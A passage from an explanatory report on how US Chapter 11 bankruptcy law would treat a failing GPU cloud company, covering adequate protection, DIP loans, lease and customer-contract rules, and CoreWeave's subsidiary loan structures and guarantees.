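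The Supreme Court set a broader limit in 2017, in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp*. Jevic, a bankrupt trucking company, had dismissed its drivers without the notice the law required, and about $1.7 million of their resulting claims had priority. The estate settled a lawsuit against its senior lenders for $3.7 million, and the parties agreed to distribute the money and dismiss the case without a plan. Some of the money went to general unsecured creditors and none to the drivers, although the drivers ranked higher. The lower courts approved the deal because they saw no better alternative. The company could not afford a plan, and in a liquidation the money would probably have gone to the lenders.

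The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. It held that a court may not approve a final distribution of this kind that breaks the order of priority unless the affected creditors consent. SCOTUSblog's *Bankruptcy priority rules may not be evaded in Chapter 11 structured dismissals* notes that the decision casts serious doubt on gifts from lenders to junior classes, though the justices never mentioned the practice.

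After the ruling, courts can still approve payments early in a case that help keep the company operating, such as overdue wages and full payment of certain suppliers it cannot operate without. A neocloud would probably ask to pay its electricity supplier or the firm that maintains its servers in this way. Two unsecured creditors with identical legal rights can therefore recover very different amounts, depending on how badly the company needs them.

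### The United Kingdom's more flexible rule

British law lets a company impose a restructuring plan on a dissenting class without following an absolute priority rule. According to Landry's *Enhancing Rescue in Chapter 11*, an early government proposal included such a rule but let judges depart from it. Parliament left the rule out when it created the restructuring plan in 2020. A class approves a plan if at least 75% of its votes, counted by value, are in favour. An English court can override a class that votes no if the plan leaves none of its members worse off than they would be under the most likely alternative, and if at least one class with a genuine economic interest in that alternative approves. Even if both conditions are met, the judge may decline to override the class.

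If the alternative for the $6 billion neocloud were a liquidation that left the noteholders with nothing, the two conditions alone would permit a plan that paid them a few cents on the dollar and let the shareholders keep the company. In the United States, the noteholders could vote against the plan, and the absolute priority rule would then stop the shareholders from keeping anything on account of their old shares.

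The Court of Appeal has since narrowed the difference. In January 2024 it overturned the plan of Adler, a German property group, which repaid bondholders of equal rank in order of maturity, leaving those with the latest dates with more of the risk. In April 2025 it upheld the plan of Thames Water, a water company, but said judges should ask how a plan shares the benefits of a rescue even when the objecting creditors would have received nothing without the plan. In July 2025 it overturned the plan of Petrofac, an oil-services company, because the company had not justified how it divided those benefits between the investors putting in new money and the creditors it was overriding.

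The European Union's 2019 restructuring directive lets member states choose a middle course, the relative priority rule. Under this rule, a dissenting class must be treated better than the classes below it, but it need not be paid in full before they receive anything. Seymour and Schwarcz (2021), in *Corporate Restructuring Under Relative and Absolute Priority Default Rules*, call the rule innovative but controversial.

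## What happens in a computing company's Chapter 11 case

A bankrupt neocloud has to keep operating for months before anyone divides its value. Customers pay only for working GPUs, and the GPUs lose value every month whether or not they are running. During those months the court decides who bears that loss, who may lend the company money, and which landlords, suppliers and customers keep their contracts.

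### The first days

The case begins when the company files a petition. Its managers normally stay in charge, and an automatic stay immediately bars creditors from suing the company, collecting old debts, seizing its property or taking new liens on it. Congress's notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 361. Adequate protection* explain that without a stay, the creditors who acted first would collect at the expense of the others. A chip lender therefore cannot remove the GPUs, or use customer payments in an account it controls to reduce its loan.

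The automatic stay generally protects only companies that have filed for bankruptcy, so it may not cover GPUs owned by a subsidiary that has not filed.

The money in those accounts is cash collateral, meaning cash subject to a lien, and the company needs the lender's consent or a court order to spend it. A neocloud with no other cash would need that order within days to pay for electricity and wages. Companies often combine this request with others in one motion. In its *Debtor's Motion for Entry of Interim and Final Orders* (2026), SiFi Networks America, which builds fibre-optic networks, asked a Delaware court to approve a new loan, the use of cash collateral and protection for the existing noteholder.

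A filing also weakens a lender's claim on future income. Under section 552 of the Bankruptcy Code, a lien generally does not cover property that the company acquires after filing, unless that property is the proceeds of earlier collateral. A chip lender will argue that next month's customer payments are proceeds of a pledged contract. The noteholders can reply that the company earned the money after filing, with electricity and labour paid for partly from lien-free assets that would otherwise help repay them. In 1994 Congress amended the law in favour of hotel lenders, who had the same problem with room revenue, but it has not done this for computing. Chip lenders will therefore probably demand a new lien on income earned after the filing before they let the company spend cash pledged to them.

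A lender may also ask the court to lift the stay. The court must do so for cause, including a lack of adequate protection for the lender's interest, or if the property is worth less than the debts secured on it and the company does not need it for an effective reorganisation. An operating neocloud can usually show that it needs GPUs that are earning rent, but it would struggle to show that it needs racks no customer wants. The stay ends for that property 30 days after the request unless the court acts. After a preliminary hearing, the court may keep the stay in place until a final hearing.

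### Paying lenders for the chips' lost value

Adequate protection compensates a lender for the value its collateral loses during the stay. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Adequate Protection* describes it as a trade in which the company may keep and use pledged property if it protects the lender against that loss.

The company can make cash payments equal to the fall in value, give the lender a lien on other property, or offer something else that provides the "indubitable equivalent" of what the lender had. A promise to rank the lender's loss among the costs of the case does not qualify, because there may not be enough money to pay those costs.

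Most borrowers can afford the protection because buildings and factories lose value slowly, but GPUs lose value quickly. Suppose a lender has a $4 billion loan secured on GPUs worth $3 billion, and the GPUs lose 30% of their value in a year. The company would owe the lender $900 million for that year, or $75 million a month. If the collateral were a $3 billion building that lost 3% of its value, the company would owe $90 million. The company does stop paying interest on the loan, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that a lender whose collateral is worth less than its loan has no right to compensation for the delay itself. But at 9%, that saves the company only $360 million a year.

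A neocloud with a good customer can afford protection payments. After one year, the small neocloud described earlier owed $83.6 million on GPUs worth $60 million. If the GPUs fell to $40 million during a year in bankruptcy, the lender could ask for $20 million to cover the loss. The company has $30 million a year left after running costs, so it can pay as long as the customer stays. If the customer leaves, it can't pay, and the court will probably let the lender take the GPUs. In Hillcrest Ventures, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California lifted the stay partly because the debtor could not afford protection payments.

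A lender may already have enough protection if its collateral is worth more than its loan, a margin known as an equity cushion. Courts almost uniformly accept a cushion of 20% or more and reject one under 11%, according to a ruling cited by the law firm Proskauer. These thresholds are a poor guide for GPUs. If GPUs worth $100 million secure an $80 million loan at 10% interest and lose $2.5 million of value a month, the falling value and accruing interest use up the 20% cushion in about six months.

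A replacement lien, the second form of protection, has value only if the company has property that it has not already pledged. Courts often combine protections. In a recent case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas gave a bank a replacement lien, a high-priority claim and monthly reports on inventory and customer invoices. The company also had to pay into a reserve account if those assets fell below their level at the time of filing.

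Lenders and companies will argue over how fast GPUs lose value, and each may later reverse its position. In a hearing on adequate protection, the lender gains from a high starting value and a steep decline, because the payments cover the loss in value. When the same lender wants the company's shares under a plan, it will argue that the GPUs and the business around them are worth little. The notes to the U.S. Code allow for this, since a court may use any value between that of a forced sale and that of a going concern, and a valuation made for one hearing does not bind the court at the next.

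If the protection proves too small, the lender receives a claim that ranks ahead of most other costs of the case. That helps only if the company has money to pay it. *The Bankruptcy Quarterly Q2 2026* (2026), a review by the credit-research firm Octus, reports that a New Jersey judge confirmed a liquidation plan for Del Monte Foods that set aside nothing for the adequate protection claim of a minority of its lenders, who appealed.

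### Why aircraft lenders have a stronger position

An airline's lenders do not have to argue about depreciation for long, because under the U.S. Code's *§ 1110. Aircraft equipment and vessels*, the stay protects the aircraft for only 60 days. Within that time the airline must agree, with the court's approval, to meet all its obligations under the loan or lease, and must cure its earlier defaults. Otherwise the lender or lessor can take the aircraft back, and the court cannot prevent it. The two sides may agree to a longer period, and airlines can use the deadline to renegotiate.

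Before 1978, aircraft lessors and some sellers could repossess without a waiting period, which gave them a veto over an airline's reorganisation. Congress then compromised: it kept most of their protection but gave the airline a chance to keep its fleet if it paid.

No rule like section 1110 of the Bankruptcy Code covers GPUs. Section 1110 covers only aircraft, engines, propellers, appliances, spare parts and certain ships, and applies only when the borrower is a licensed air or water carrier. A parallel provision in the Code's subchapter on railroad reorganization covers rolling stock. According to Congress's notes, courts should read section 1110 narrowly and protect only the interests it names.

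Under a rule like the one for aircraft, the small neocloud would have 60 days to pay its arrears and resume its yearly payments of $26.4 million, or hand over the GPUs to its lender. Under the ordinary rule, it could keep them for the whole case and pay $20 million a year, or less if the court accepts that they are losing value more slowly. GPUs lose value much faster than aircraft, so their lenders have a greater need to repossess them quickly, but they have less right to do so. This is one reason to lend to a separate subsidiary.

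### New loans and the control that comes with them

A neocloud that files for bankruptcy will usually need new money, particularly if it has half-built sites. It cannot demand the undrawn part of its existing loans, because Section 365 bars a bankrupt company from taking over a contract to lend it money. Lenders on a delayed draw loan can therefore stop funding even if they had committed billions of dollars.

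The U.S. Code's *§ 364. Obtaining credit* sets conditions on the liens that a court can give a DIP lender. The company must show that it cannot get an unsecured loan whose repayment ranks as a cost of the case. Even then, the court can place the new loan ahead of an existing lien only if the company cannot borrow any other way and proves that the existing lender has adequate protection.

A company in Chapter 11 will find it hard to protect its existing lenders from a new loan that ranks ahead of theirs when its GPUs are worth less than the loan they already secure. If a $0.5 billion debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan ranks ahead of a $4 billion loan secured by $3 billion of GPUs, the old lenders have $2.5 billion of collateral left. The company could argue that the new loan protects them by keeping the GPUs installed and earning rent, but Proskauer reports that companies rarely make this argument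 and usually lose when they do. In practice, the old lenders therefore either provide the DIP loan themselves or decide whose loan they will accept.

Lenders often provide the DIP loan only if the court lets them move some of their old debt into it, which is called a roll-up. At Del Monte, lenders advanced $165 million of new money and converted $247.5 million of their old loans into DIP debt, or $1.50 of old debt for each new dollar. In cases filed in the second quarter of 2026, Octus found proposed ratios of 2 to 1 at Trinseo, a plastics maker, and 3 to 1 at Sleep Number, a mattress company, while some companies proposed no roll-up.

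A roll-up moves money from lenders who do not take part to lenders who do, even though both began with equal rights. In the earlier example of a neocloud worth $4 billion, the secured lenders recovered $3.5 billion, or 87.5% of what they were owed. If some of them roll $0.6 billion of the old loan into the DIP facility, that part is repaid in full and the remaining $3.4 billion shares $2.9 billion, a recovery of 85.3%. A fund that holds $1 billion of the old loan and does not take part recovers about $22 million less as a result. A roll-up also makes a plan harder to finance, because the company normally has to repay a DIP loan in cash but could have repaid the old loan over several years or in shares.

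The excluded Del Monte lenders pointed to a common clause in loan agreements that requires lenders to share any payment. The judge, Michael Kaplan, ruled in 2026 that the roll-up was not a payment, but that the DIP lenders might have to share what they later collected on the rolled-up debt, after he had valued it. He also noted that the excluded lenders had declined a chance to fund the loan, and that DIP lenders are not always repaid. Similar disputes may arise over CoreWeave's syndicated loans, which have many holders.

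DIP lenders influence the case mainly through the loan's conditions. In a sample of cases from 2001, Ayotte and Morrison found that senior lenders exercised control through strict terms such as line-by-line limits on spending, and that about 70% of chief executives had lost their jobs in the two years before the filing. A neocloud's DIP budget might cover electricity and repairs but no new GPUs, and the loan might fall due unless the company accepts a buyer by a fixed date. Unsecured creditors mainly respond by objecting in court, and they sometimes win. In 2026 a Texas judge refused an emergency DIP loan to Ascend Elements, a battery-materials company, because the company had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without the money.

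### A sale or a plan

A case usually ends with a sale of the business, a reorganisation plan, or a sale followed by a plan that distributes the proceeds. Under section 363 of the Code, the court can approve a sale before any vote on a plan. The company typically signs a contract with a first bidder, whose offer sets a minimum price, and then invites higher offers at an auction. The process can take two or three months. The buyer can take the assets free of existing liens, which attach to the sale proceeds instead, and can choose which contracts to take over. A large cloud provider might buy a neocloud's buildings, power and best customer contracts and leave the rest.

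At such an auction, a secured lender can bid its debt instead of cash, which is called credit bidding. If the lenders in the example have a $4 billion lien on the whole company and the best cash offer is $3.2 billion, they can win by bidding $3.5 billion of their loan. They must still pay cash for any debt that ranks ahead of theirs, such as the $0.5 billion of DIP borrowing and costs, and for overdue bills under the contracts they want to keep. Credit bidding protects lenders from a sale at a low price. But a lender can credit bid only for its own collateral, so a lender with a lien on the GPUs alone could buy them and still have no building to run them in.

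The Supreme Court protected the right to credit bid in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012). RadLAX had borrowed $142 million to buy a hotel at Los Angeles airport and build a car park beside it. It ran out of money in 2009, still owing more than $120 million. Its plan proposed to auction the property, bar the bank from credit bidding and give the bank the cash proceeds. RadLAX relied on the part of the cramdown rule that lets a plan override a secured lender's objection by giving the lender the indubitable equivalent of its claim. All eight participating justices held that a company could not use this general wording to avoid a separate part of the rule, which requires a chance to credit bid when property is sold free of the lender's lien.

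Under section 363 a court can restrict credit bidding for cause. When the electric-car maker Fisker Automotive went bankrupt, an investor held a government loan with $168 million outstanding, which it had bought for $25 million. The investor wanted to bid the debt for the company, but the only serious rival said it would not take part if the investor could use the full amount. In 2014 the judge capped the credit bid at $25 million, and the rival won the auction with an offer worth about $149 million. A fund that buys a neocloud's loans at a discount could face the same objection, especially if its lien on some assets may be invalid.

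Ayotte and Morrison's statistics suggest that noteholders should worry most about a hurried sale when the chip lenders are fully covered. GPUs make it harder to choose between a quick sale and a longer search, because a year spent looking for a better price costs $900 million in the example above. A noteholder who asks for more time therefore has to show that the rest of the business will gain more than that.

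If no buyer offers enough, the company can reorganise under a plan and remain an independent neocloud owned by its former creditors. When it leaves bankruptcy, it has to raise enough cash to repay the DIP loan, settle overdue amounts on the contracts it keeps, and resume buying GPUs.

### Keeping, rejecting and transferring contracts

Some of a neocloud's most important assets are contracts that give it the use of a building, a supply of electricity, and customers' promises to pay. Under Section 365, the company may keep or reject a lease or executory contract if the court approves. Most courts define an executory contract as one under which both sides still have significant duties.

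To keep a contract, the company must pay what it owes under it, compensate the other party for losses, and show that it can perform in future. It must keep the whole contract, including any unfavourable terms. If it rejects a contract, it stops performing and the other party receives a claim for damages. The U.S. Code's *§ 502. Allowance of claims or interests* treats that claim as if it had arisen before the filing, so it is normally unsecured.

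The company can also transfer a contract it keeps to a buyer, even if the contract forbids transfers, as long as the buyer can show that it will perform. The bankrupt company is not liable for breaches that happen after the transfer. The main exception covers contracts that other law makes personal to one party. Courts often put patent and copyright licences in this group, so the buyer of a neocloud might need new software licences.

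The other party cannot end a contract merely because the company filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract allows it. Other rules differ by type of contract, and the table lists the main ones in the U.S. Code for Chapter 11.

| Contract | Company's deadline to decide | What it pays before deciding | Claim if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre lease | 120 days, plus 90 if the court agrees | Rent due from the filing date | Unsecured and capped |
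| True lease of GPUs | Confirmation of a plan, unless the court sets an earlier date | Rent due from the 60th day | Unsecured, no special cap |
| Customer contract | Confirmation of a plan, unless the court sets an earlier date | Whatever it costs to deliver the service | Unsecured, no special cap |

### Data-centre leases

A neocloud in Chapter 11 has at most 210 days to decide whether to keep or reject each building lease, and less if the court confirms a plan sooner. Any further extension needs the landlord's written consent. If the company misses the deadline, the law treats the lease as rejected, and the company must leave the building at once.

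This is a short time for a company that may not yet know which customers it will keep. If it keeps a lease and later gives it up, the landlord gets up to two years' rent as a cost of the case, ahead of unsecured creditors. The shortage of powered buildings makes the deadline more dangerous, because a landlord with a better tenant waiting has good reason to refuse an extension.

When a bankrupt company rejects a lease, the law caps the landlord's claim at one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, but not more than three years' rent. The landlord can also claim any unpaid rent that was already due. The small neocloud pays $4 million a year and has 14 years left on its lease, so its remaining rent is $56 million. The cap is 15% of that, or $8.4 million. If unsecured creditors recover 30%, the landlord receives about $2.5 million and gets its building back.

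If CoreWeave rejected all $40.7 billion of its leases that had not yet begun, the cap would limit landlords' claims to about $6.1 billion, assuming level rents and terms of between seven and twenty years. Some courts apply the 15% to the remaining time on the lease rather than the remaining rent, which gives landlords less when rents rise each year.

Landlords often ask for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. The bank's money does not belong to the bankrupt company, so a landlord might hope to collect more than the cap on its claim. In 2026, a Delaware judge in the Tupperware case refused to dismiss a lawsuit that sought to apply the cap to such a payment, according to Octus.

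The cap on damages claims applies only to a true lease of real property. An agreement to supply space, power and cooling for a customer's servers might count as a contract for services, and the operator's claim would then be uncapped. Some landlords lease several sites under one master lease, so that a tenant must keep all of them or none. In 2026 a Georgia court held that a master lease could be divided. A neocloud would want the same ruling if a single lease covered one good site and one unfinished one.

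If the rent is below the market price, the neocloud can transfer the lease to a buyer over the landlord's objection and keep the gain for its creditors.

If a landlord files for bankruptcy and rejects a lease that has already begun, the tenant may stay in the building for the rest of the term and deduct from its rent the cost of services the landlord no longer provides. This right is of limited use to a neocloud whose landlord also ran the cooling and the power connection.

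### Electricity

Many neoclouds get their power from their landlords as part of the building lease. Until a neocloud decides whether to keep the lease, it can require the landlord to supply power only if it pays for that power under the lease.

If the neocloud buys electricity directly from a utility, section 366 of the Code prevents the utility from cutting off service just because of the filing or an old unpaid bill. The utility can ask for assurance of future payment, such as a cash deposit or a letter of credit, and may stop service if it has not received satisfactory assurance within 30 days of the filing. The court can change the amount. For a neocloud that spends $20 million a month on electricity, a deposit of two months' bills would take $40 million out of its DIP loan in the first month of the case.

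A long-term contract with a power trader may be less secure. The Code lets certain traders end a forward contract (an agreement to buy a commodity at a later date) because the other side has filed for bankruptcy. In 2012 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi treated a property manager's electricity contract as a forward contract. That case was about recovering past payments, but the right to terminate depends on the same definition. If the market price of power has risen above the contract price, a trader will want to use that right, and the neocloud could have to replace its cheap power at the higher price while in bankruptcy.

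### Leases of GPUs

A company that leases its GPUs may in effect be buying them on credit, and the distinction can change a creditor's recovery by millions of dollars. If the lease is a true lease, the company must either pay in full to keep the GPUs or return them. If it is a disguised loan, the lessor is a lender whose claim is secured only up to the value of the GPUs, and it may lose its lien if it never publicly registered its interest.

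Suppose a neocloud has $50 million of payments left on leased GPUs that are now worth $30 million, and it wants to keep them. Under a true lease, it must pay the full $50 million on schedule, plus any arrears. If the court rules that the lease is a disguised loan, the lessor has a $30 million secured claim and a $20 million unsecured claim. If unsecured claims recover 30%, the lessor gets $36 million. The neocloud therefore has good reason to seek this ruling, unless it plans to return the GPUs.

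According to notes to the U.S. Code about leases of property such as buildings, whether a lease is really a loan depends on its economic substance, not its label. If the lessee can own the asset at the end for little or nothing, that suggests a loan, because the lessor never expected to get anything valuable back. State commercial law has a more exact test for equipment. A lease that the lessee cannot cancel is a loan if it lasts for the rest of the equipment's economic life, or if the lessee can buy the equipment at the end for a nominal price.

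The first part of that test makes GPU leases unusually vulnerable to being treated as liens. After a five-year lease, an aircraft still has most of its useful life left, but GPUs may have very little, and a creditor could argue that the parties expected this when they signed. The lessor would have to show that the GPUs were expected to keep earning money well beyond five years. Lenders and noteholders disagree about the same question when they value the whole company. Lessors can protect themselves by registering their interest in case a court calls it a lien.

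### Customers who have paid in advance

A customer that pays as it goes is in a fairly strong position. If the contract is profitable for the company, the company or its buyer will want to keep it, and must then cure any past defaults and deliver the promised computing. A customer that locked in a low price is at greater risk, because the company might reject the contract and rent the GPUs to someone else.

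A company in Chapter 11 has more reason to drop a customer that has paid in advance. Suppose the small neocloud files with three years left on a $40 million-a-year contract. If the customer pays monthly, the contract earns the company $30 million a year after running costs. If the customer has already paid the full $120 million, the company would spend $10 million a year to deliver the computing and receive no more cash. It would do better to stop and rent the GPUs to someone else, even at $25 million a year. The customer would then have an unsecured claim for $120 million and, at a 30% recovery rate, would get back $36 million, possibly in shares. A court might also find that the contract was no longer executory because the customer had nothing left to do, in which case the company could not take it over under section 365.

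Customer prepayments have become a major source of money for CoreWeave. In November 2026 its executives told investors that 70% of the year's deals included prepayments, with some customers paying up to the full contract value upfront, according to Cape Fear Advisors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) observes that this funding does not appear as debt. In a bankruptcy, though, the customers would be creditors. If CoreWeave had delivered none of the computing behind the $9 billion of prepayments and deposits it expected by early 2027, the customers' claims would equal about 43% of the company's roughly $20.8 billion of notes.

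These claims reduce what other unsecured creditors receive. The neocloud in the earlier example had $1.5 billion left for $5 billion of notes, a recovery of 30%. If customers also have $2 billion of claims for undelivered computing, the same $1.5 billion is divided among $7 billion of claims, and each unsecured creditor recovers about 21%.

The company might ask the court for permission to honour prepayments anyway. Bankrupt airlines and retailers often get permission to honour tickets and gift cards because they would otherwise lose their customers. A neocloud could make the same argument about a large AI developer that it hopes to serve for years. Its lenders would probably object if the prepaid computing was worth billions of dollars and used up GPUs in which they had a lien.

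A customer can recover part of its prepayment by setting it against what it owes. If it has prepaid $20 million and owes $5 million for computing used before the filing, it can ask the court to lift the stay and let it set one against the other, leaving a claim for $15 million. It normally cannot do this with bills for computing used after the filing, but it may be able to reduce them under a related doctrine, recoupment, which nets sums that arise from the same transaction. Its case for recoupment is stronger if the contract applies part of the prepayment to each monthly bill.

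Some customers can negotiate better protection before they pay, such as a letter of credit, a lien on the GPUs that ranks behind the lenders', or payment in smaller instalments. If a customer waits until the neocloud is in trouble and obtains a refund or a new lien within the 90 days before the filing, the company may be able to reverse it so that all its creditors share the money.

If the service stops after the filing, a customer does not have to pay for computing it does not receive, and it can buy elsewhere. The contract belongs to the bankrupt company, so the stay applies to it, and a customer that wants to end it has to ask the court either to lift the stay or to set a date by which the company must decide whether to keep the contract. The customer may also need a court order to retrieve its models and data from drives that the company owns. Its claim for any computing it paid for after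 the filing and did not receive should count as a cost of the case, which is paid before its older claim.

A customer that ended its contract before the filing avoids these problems, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas showed in *In re Orb Energy Co* (2025). Orb hosted its customer Bitmain's bitcoin-mining servers at a site in Texas. Soon after the servers arrived in November 2024, Orb sent the bitcoin they earned to an account it controlled, which the contract prohibited. Bitmain sent several notices of breach, and in April 2025 said it would withdraw its equipment. Orb filed for Chapter 11 that August and asked to keep the contract. The court held that Bitmain's April notice had already ended the contract, even though the notice never used the word "terminate", and granted Bitmain access to its property.

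Bitmain owned its servers, whereas a neocloud's customers usually rent theirs. But the ruling on timing would help any customer that has a valid reason to terminate and does so before the filing. If several large customers terminated when a neocloud first missed its service targets, its chip lenders would begin the case with a lien on GPUs that no customer was under contract to use.

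## Loans held in separate subsidiaries

Lenders that take GPUs as collateral try to keep them out of a long Chapter 11 case by lending to a special-purpose subsidiary instead of the parent company, which is the most likely to file. The subsidiary owns the GPUs that serve one or a few customers, collects those customers' payments and has no other business. If the parent goes bankrupt, the subsidiary can in principle keep paying its loan.

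### How the cash moves

CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) governs two loans, DDTL 2.0 and DDTL 2.1, to CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV, a wholly owned subsidiary of CoreWeave, Inc. Lenders led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar agreed in 2024 to lend the subsidiary up to $7.5 billion. In September 2025 they and others added the $3 billion DDTL 2.1, which relies on one contract with Microsoft and one with OpenAI.

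The parent usually signs the customer contract, then transfers it to the borrowing subsidiary. Meta, for example, made its main agreement with the parent, according to CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*. To qualify for DDTL 2.0, a contract must allow CoreWeave to assign it to the borrower, and the customer must reserve a minimum amount of capacity. The customer also can't reduce its payments by amounts CoreWeave owes it under an unrelated contract.

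The subsidiary buys the GPUs from the parent, partly with the loan and partly with money that the parent puts in. Customers then pay into an account that the lenders control through a bank, and a calculation agent must countersign each withdrawal. Cash from the DDTL 2.1 contracts goes out in this order:

1. fees and expenses of the banks that administer the loan;
2. interest due that quarter;
3. principal due that quarter;
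4. operating expenses, but only under contracts that CoreWeave has transferred to the subsidiary;
5. whatever remains, into a reserve account.

AI computing subsidiaries pay their debt before their running costs, most of which the parent bears. Lenders to power stations and toll roads usually let the borrower pay running costs first, because a power station can't earn revenue without fuel.

The parent can take money out of the reserve account only around each quarterly payment date, and only if the subsidiary has made all its payments, is not in default, and holds a minimum amount of cash. For DDTL 2.1, that minimum is the greater of $10 million and 1% of the loan. If a later payment falls short, the reserve goes to the lenders. Spare cash from the DDTL 2.0 contracts must also cover any shortfall on DDTL 2.1 before the parent can take it, and vice versa.

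Operators accept these restrictions because they can borrow more, and more cheaply, than on the parent's promise alone. Lenders can focus on whether a rich customer will pay and whether the operator can deliver. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion backed DDTL 4.0. The loan had an investment-grade rating, meaning rating agencies saw a low risk of default. The parent paid a higher interest rate on the unsecured notes it sold a few weeks later.

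### Structural subordination

The parent's bondholders have no claim on the subsidiary. They lent to the parent, which owns the subsidiary's shares, so they benefit from the subsidiary only through whatever those shares are worth after it has paid its own creditors. Lawyers call this structural subordination. It doesn't depend on a lien, so even an unsecured supplier to the subsidiary collects from the subsidiary's assets before the parent's bondholders do.

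DDTL 5.5, CoreWeave's newest loan at the end of September, can cover at most 70% of spending on equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and the parent has to fund the rest. Suppose a subsidiary buys $1 billion of GPUs with a $700 million loan and $300 million that the parent raised by selling notes. If the GPUs and the customer contract turn out to be worth $800 million, they still cover the loan, but the parent's stake, which the noteholders funded and which loses value first, has fallen to $100 million.

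CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by Cape Fear's count. Only about $8.0 billion of the increase was in the subsidiaries that hold the chip-backed loans. The parent owed the rest directly or through vendor financing.

### What sizes the repayments

For DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, the subsidiary makes a principal payment each quarter that is large enough to pass two tests.

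The coverage test requires the cash that customers have contracted to pay to be at least 1.40 times the interest and scheduled principal left on the loan. Suppose the small neocloud from the earlier examples had put its GPUs, its $100 million loan and its customer contract into a subsidiary with this test. The customer has agreed to pay $40 million a year for five years, or $200 million, and the five loan payments come to $131.9 million, so the ratio is 1.52. If the customer negotiates the price down to $32 million a year, the contracted total falls to $160 million and the ratio to 1.21. To get back to 1.40, the subsidiary must reduce its remaining payments to $114.3 million by repaying about $13 million of principal at once.

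The other test limits the loan to a percentage, called the advance rate, of the equipment's cost after depreciation. On DDTL 2.1, the rate is 90% for equipment that serves Microsoft and 75% for equipment that serves OpenAI. For equipment that cost $1 billion and has depreciated by 20%, the loan can't exceed $720 million if the equipment serves Microsoft or $600 million if it serves OpenAI.

This limit protects lenders less than a 90% or 75% figure suggests. It is calculated from what CoreWeave paid, so a sudden fall in resale prices would not by itself force a repayment. That cost can include networking and other supporting hardware worth up to 33% of the price of the GPU servers, or about a quarter of the total. Much of that hardware would probably sell for little on its own. The lenders rely mainly on the customers' payments.

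Loans that use these tests can be repaid unevenly. CoreWeave repaid $1,847 million of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026 but only $394 million in the third quarter. Cape Fear attributes the faster early repayments to contracts that end before the loan does, but Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes the contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier loans as lasting until the debt matures. The DDTL 2.0 agreement accepted contracts as short as two years, so Cape Fear's explanation is plausible for at least part of that loan.

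The four newer loans have fixed schedules. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, the subsidiary repays a set percentage each month of the balance it owed when the borrowing period ended. The public copies of these agreements leave out the percentages, so outsiders can't calculate the payments in advance.

| Loan | Principal payments | Parent's guarantee | Owed at 30 September 2026 |
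|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | Quarterly, fixed schedule | Yes | $1,139 million |
| DDTL 2.0 | Quarterly, coverage and cost tests | Yes | $2,796 million |
| DDTL 2.1 | Quarterly, same tests, with a minimum | Yes | $2,494 million |
| DDTL 3.0 | Monthly since April 2026, fixed schedule | One of two borrowers, with limits | $2,323 million |
| DDTL 4.0 | Monthly by mid-2027, fixed schedule | "Bad acts" only | $4,583 million |
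| DDTL 5.0 | Monthly from November 2026, fixed schedule | Yes | $2,749 million |
| DDTL 5.5 | Monthly from February 2027, fixed schedule | Yes | $1,555 million |

A fixed repayment schedule is easier to plan for, but it doesn't speed up when a customer contract weakens. Lenders make up for this with other terms. A loan backed by an OpenAI contract includes a ratio that counts what CoreWeave has actually billed and received, according to an amendment reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a website that republishes company filings. Under the DDTL 5.0 agreement, certain problems with important contracts are an event of default.

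The repayment schedule matters most when the loan outlasts the contract. CoreWeave described DDTL 5.5 as a loan of about five years backed by contracts that average about three years. If the small neocloud's contract ended after three years, the subsidiary would have no customer, and after three of its five payments it would still owe $45.8 million.

### When a customer contract is cut

A customer and an operator could weaken the tests by renegotiating their contract. Suppose the small neocloud's customer asks to pay $25 million a year for eight years instead of $40 million a year for five, which keeps the total at $200 million. If the loan also ran for eight years, the coverage test might allow slower repayment, and the lenders would wait longer for their money while the chips securing the loan aged.

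The DDTL 2.1 lenders closed this gap with a clause that sets a minimum for every repayment. When they made the loan, they and CoreWeave agreed a spreadsheet of projected customer payments and the resulting repayments. No later change to a customer contract, including an extension, can reduce a repayment below the amount in that spreadsheet unless the lenders consent. In the example, the subsidiary would receive $25 million a year but have to pay $26.4 million, before any running costs. Cape Fear points out that the difference has to come from somewhere other than the contract. The most likely source is the parent, which guarantees the loan.

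Under the clause, repayments can rise but not fall. If a customer cuts the price without extending the contract, the coverage test can require a larger payment just as the subsidiary's income drops. If the customer ends an important contract, CoreWeave has 90 days to replace it with a similar one from a comparable customer before the loss becomes an event of default.

Lenders reasonably want this protection, but it transfers the risk to the parent's other creditors. A concession that keeps a struggling customer might be best for the business as a whole, but the noteholders would bear its cost while the DDTL 2.1 lenders were still paid on schedule.

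### What a guarantee costs the noteholders

A guarantee gives the lender a claim on the parent as well as the subsidiary. Suppose a subsidiary owes a lender $3 billion and its assets sell for $2 billion. The parent owes $5 billion on unsecured notes and has $1.2 billion to distribute.

Without a guarantee, the lender takes the subsidiary's $2 billion and recovers 66.7%. The noteholders share the parent's $1.2 billion and recover 24%.

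If the parent guaranteed the loan, the lender has a claim against the parent alongside the noteholders. It can claim the full $3 billion, even though it is short by only $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in 1935, in *Ivanhoe Building & Loan Association v. Orr*. A secured lender usually has only a deficiency claim, but that rule applies when the collateral belongs to the bankrupt company. In *Ivanhoe* the mortgaged property belonged to someone else, so the Court held that the lender did not have to subtract its value from the debt. The same reasoning applies to a chip lender's claim against the parent, because the GPUs belong to the subsidiary.

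The parent therefore faces $8 billion of claims and pays each of them 1.2 / 8, or 15%.

| Lender's claim on the parent | Lender recovers | Noteholders recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 billion (66.7%) | $1.20 billion (24%) |
| Only the $1 billion shortfall | $2.20 billion (73.3%) | $1.00 billion (20%) |
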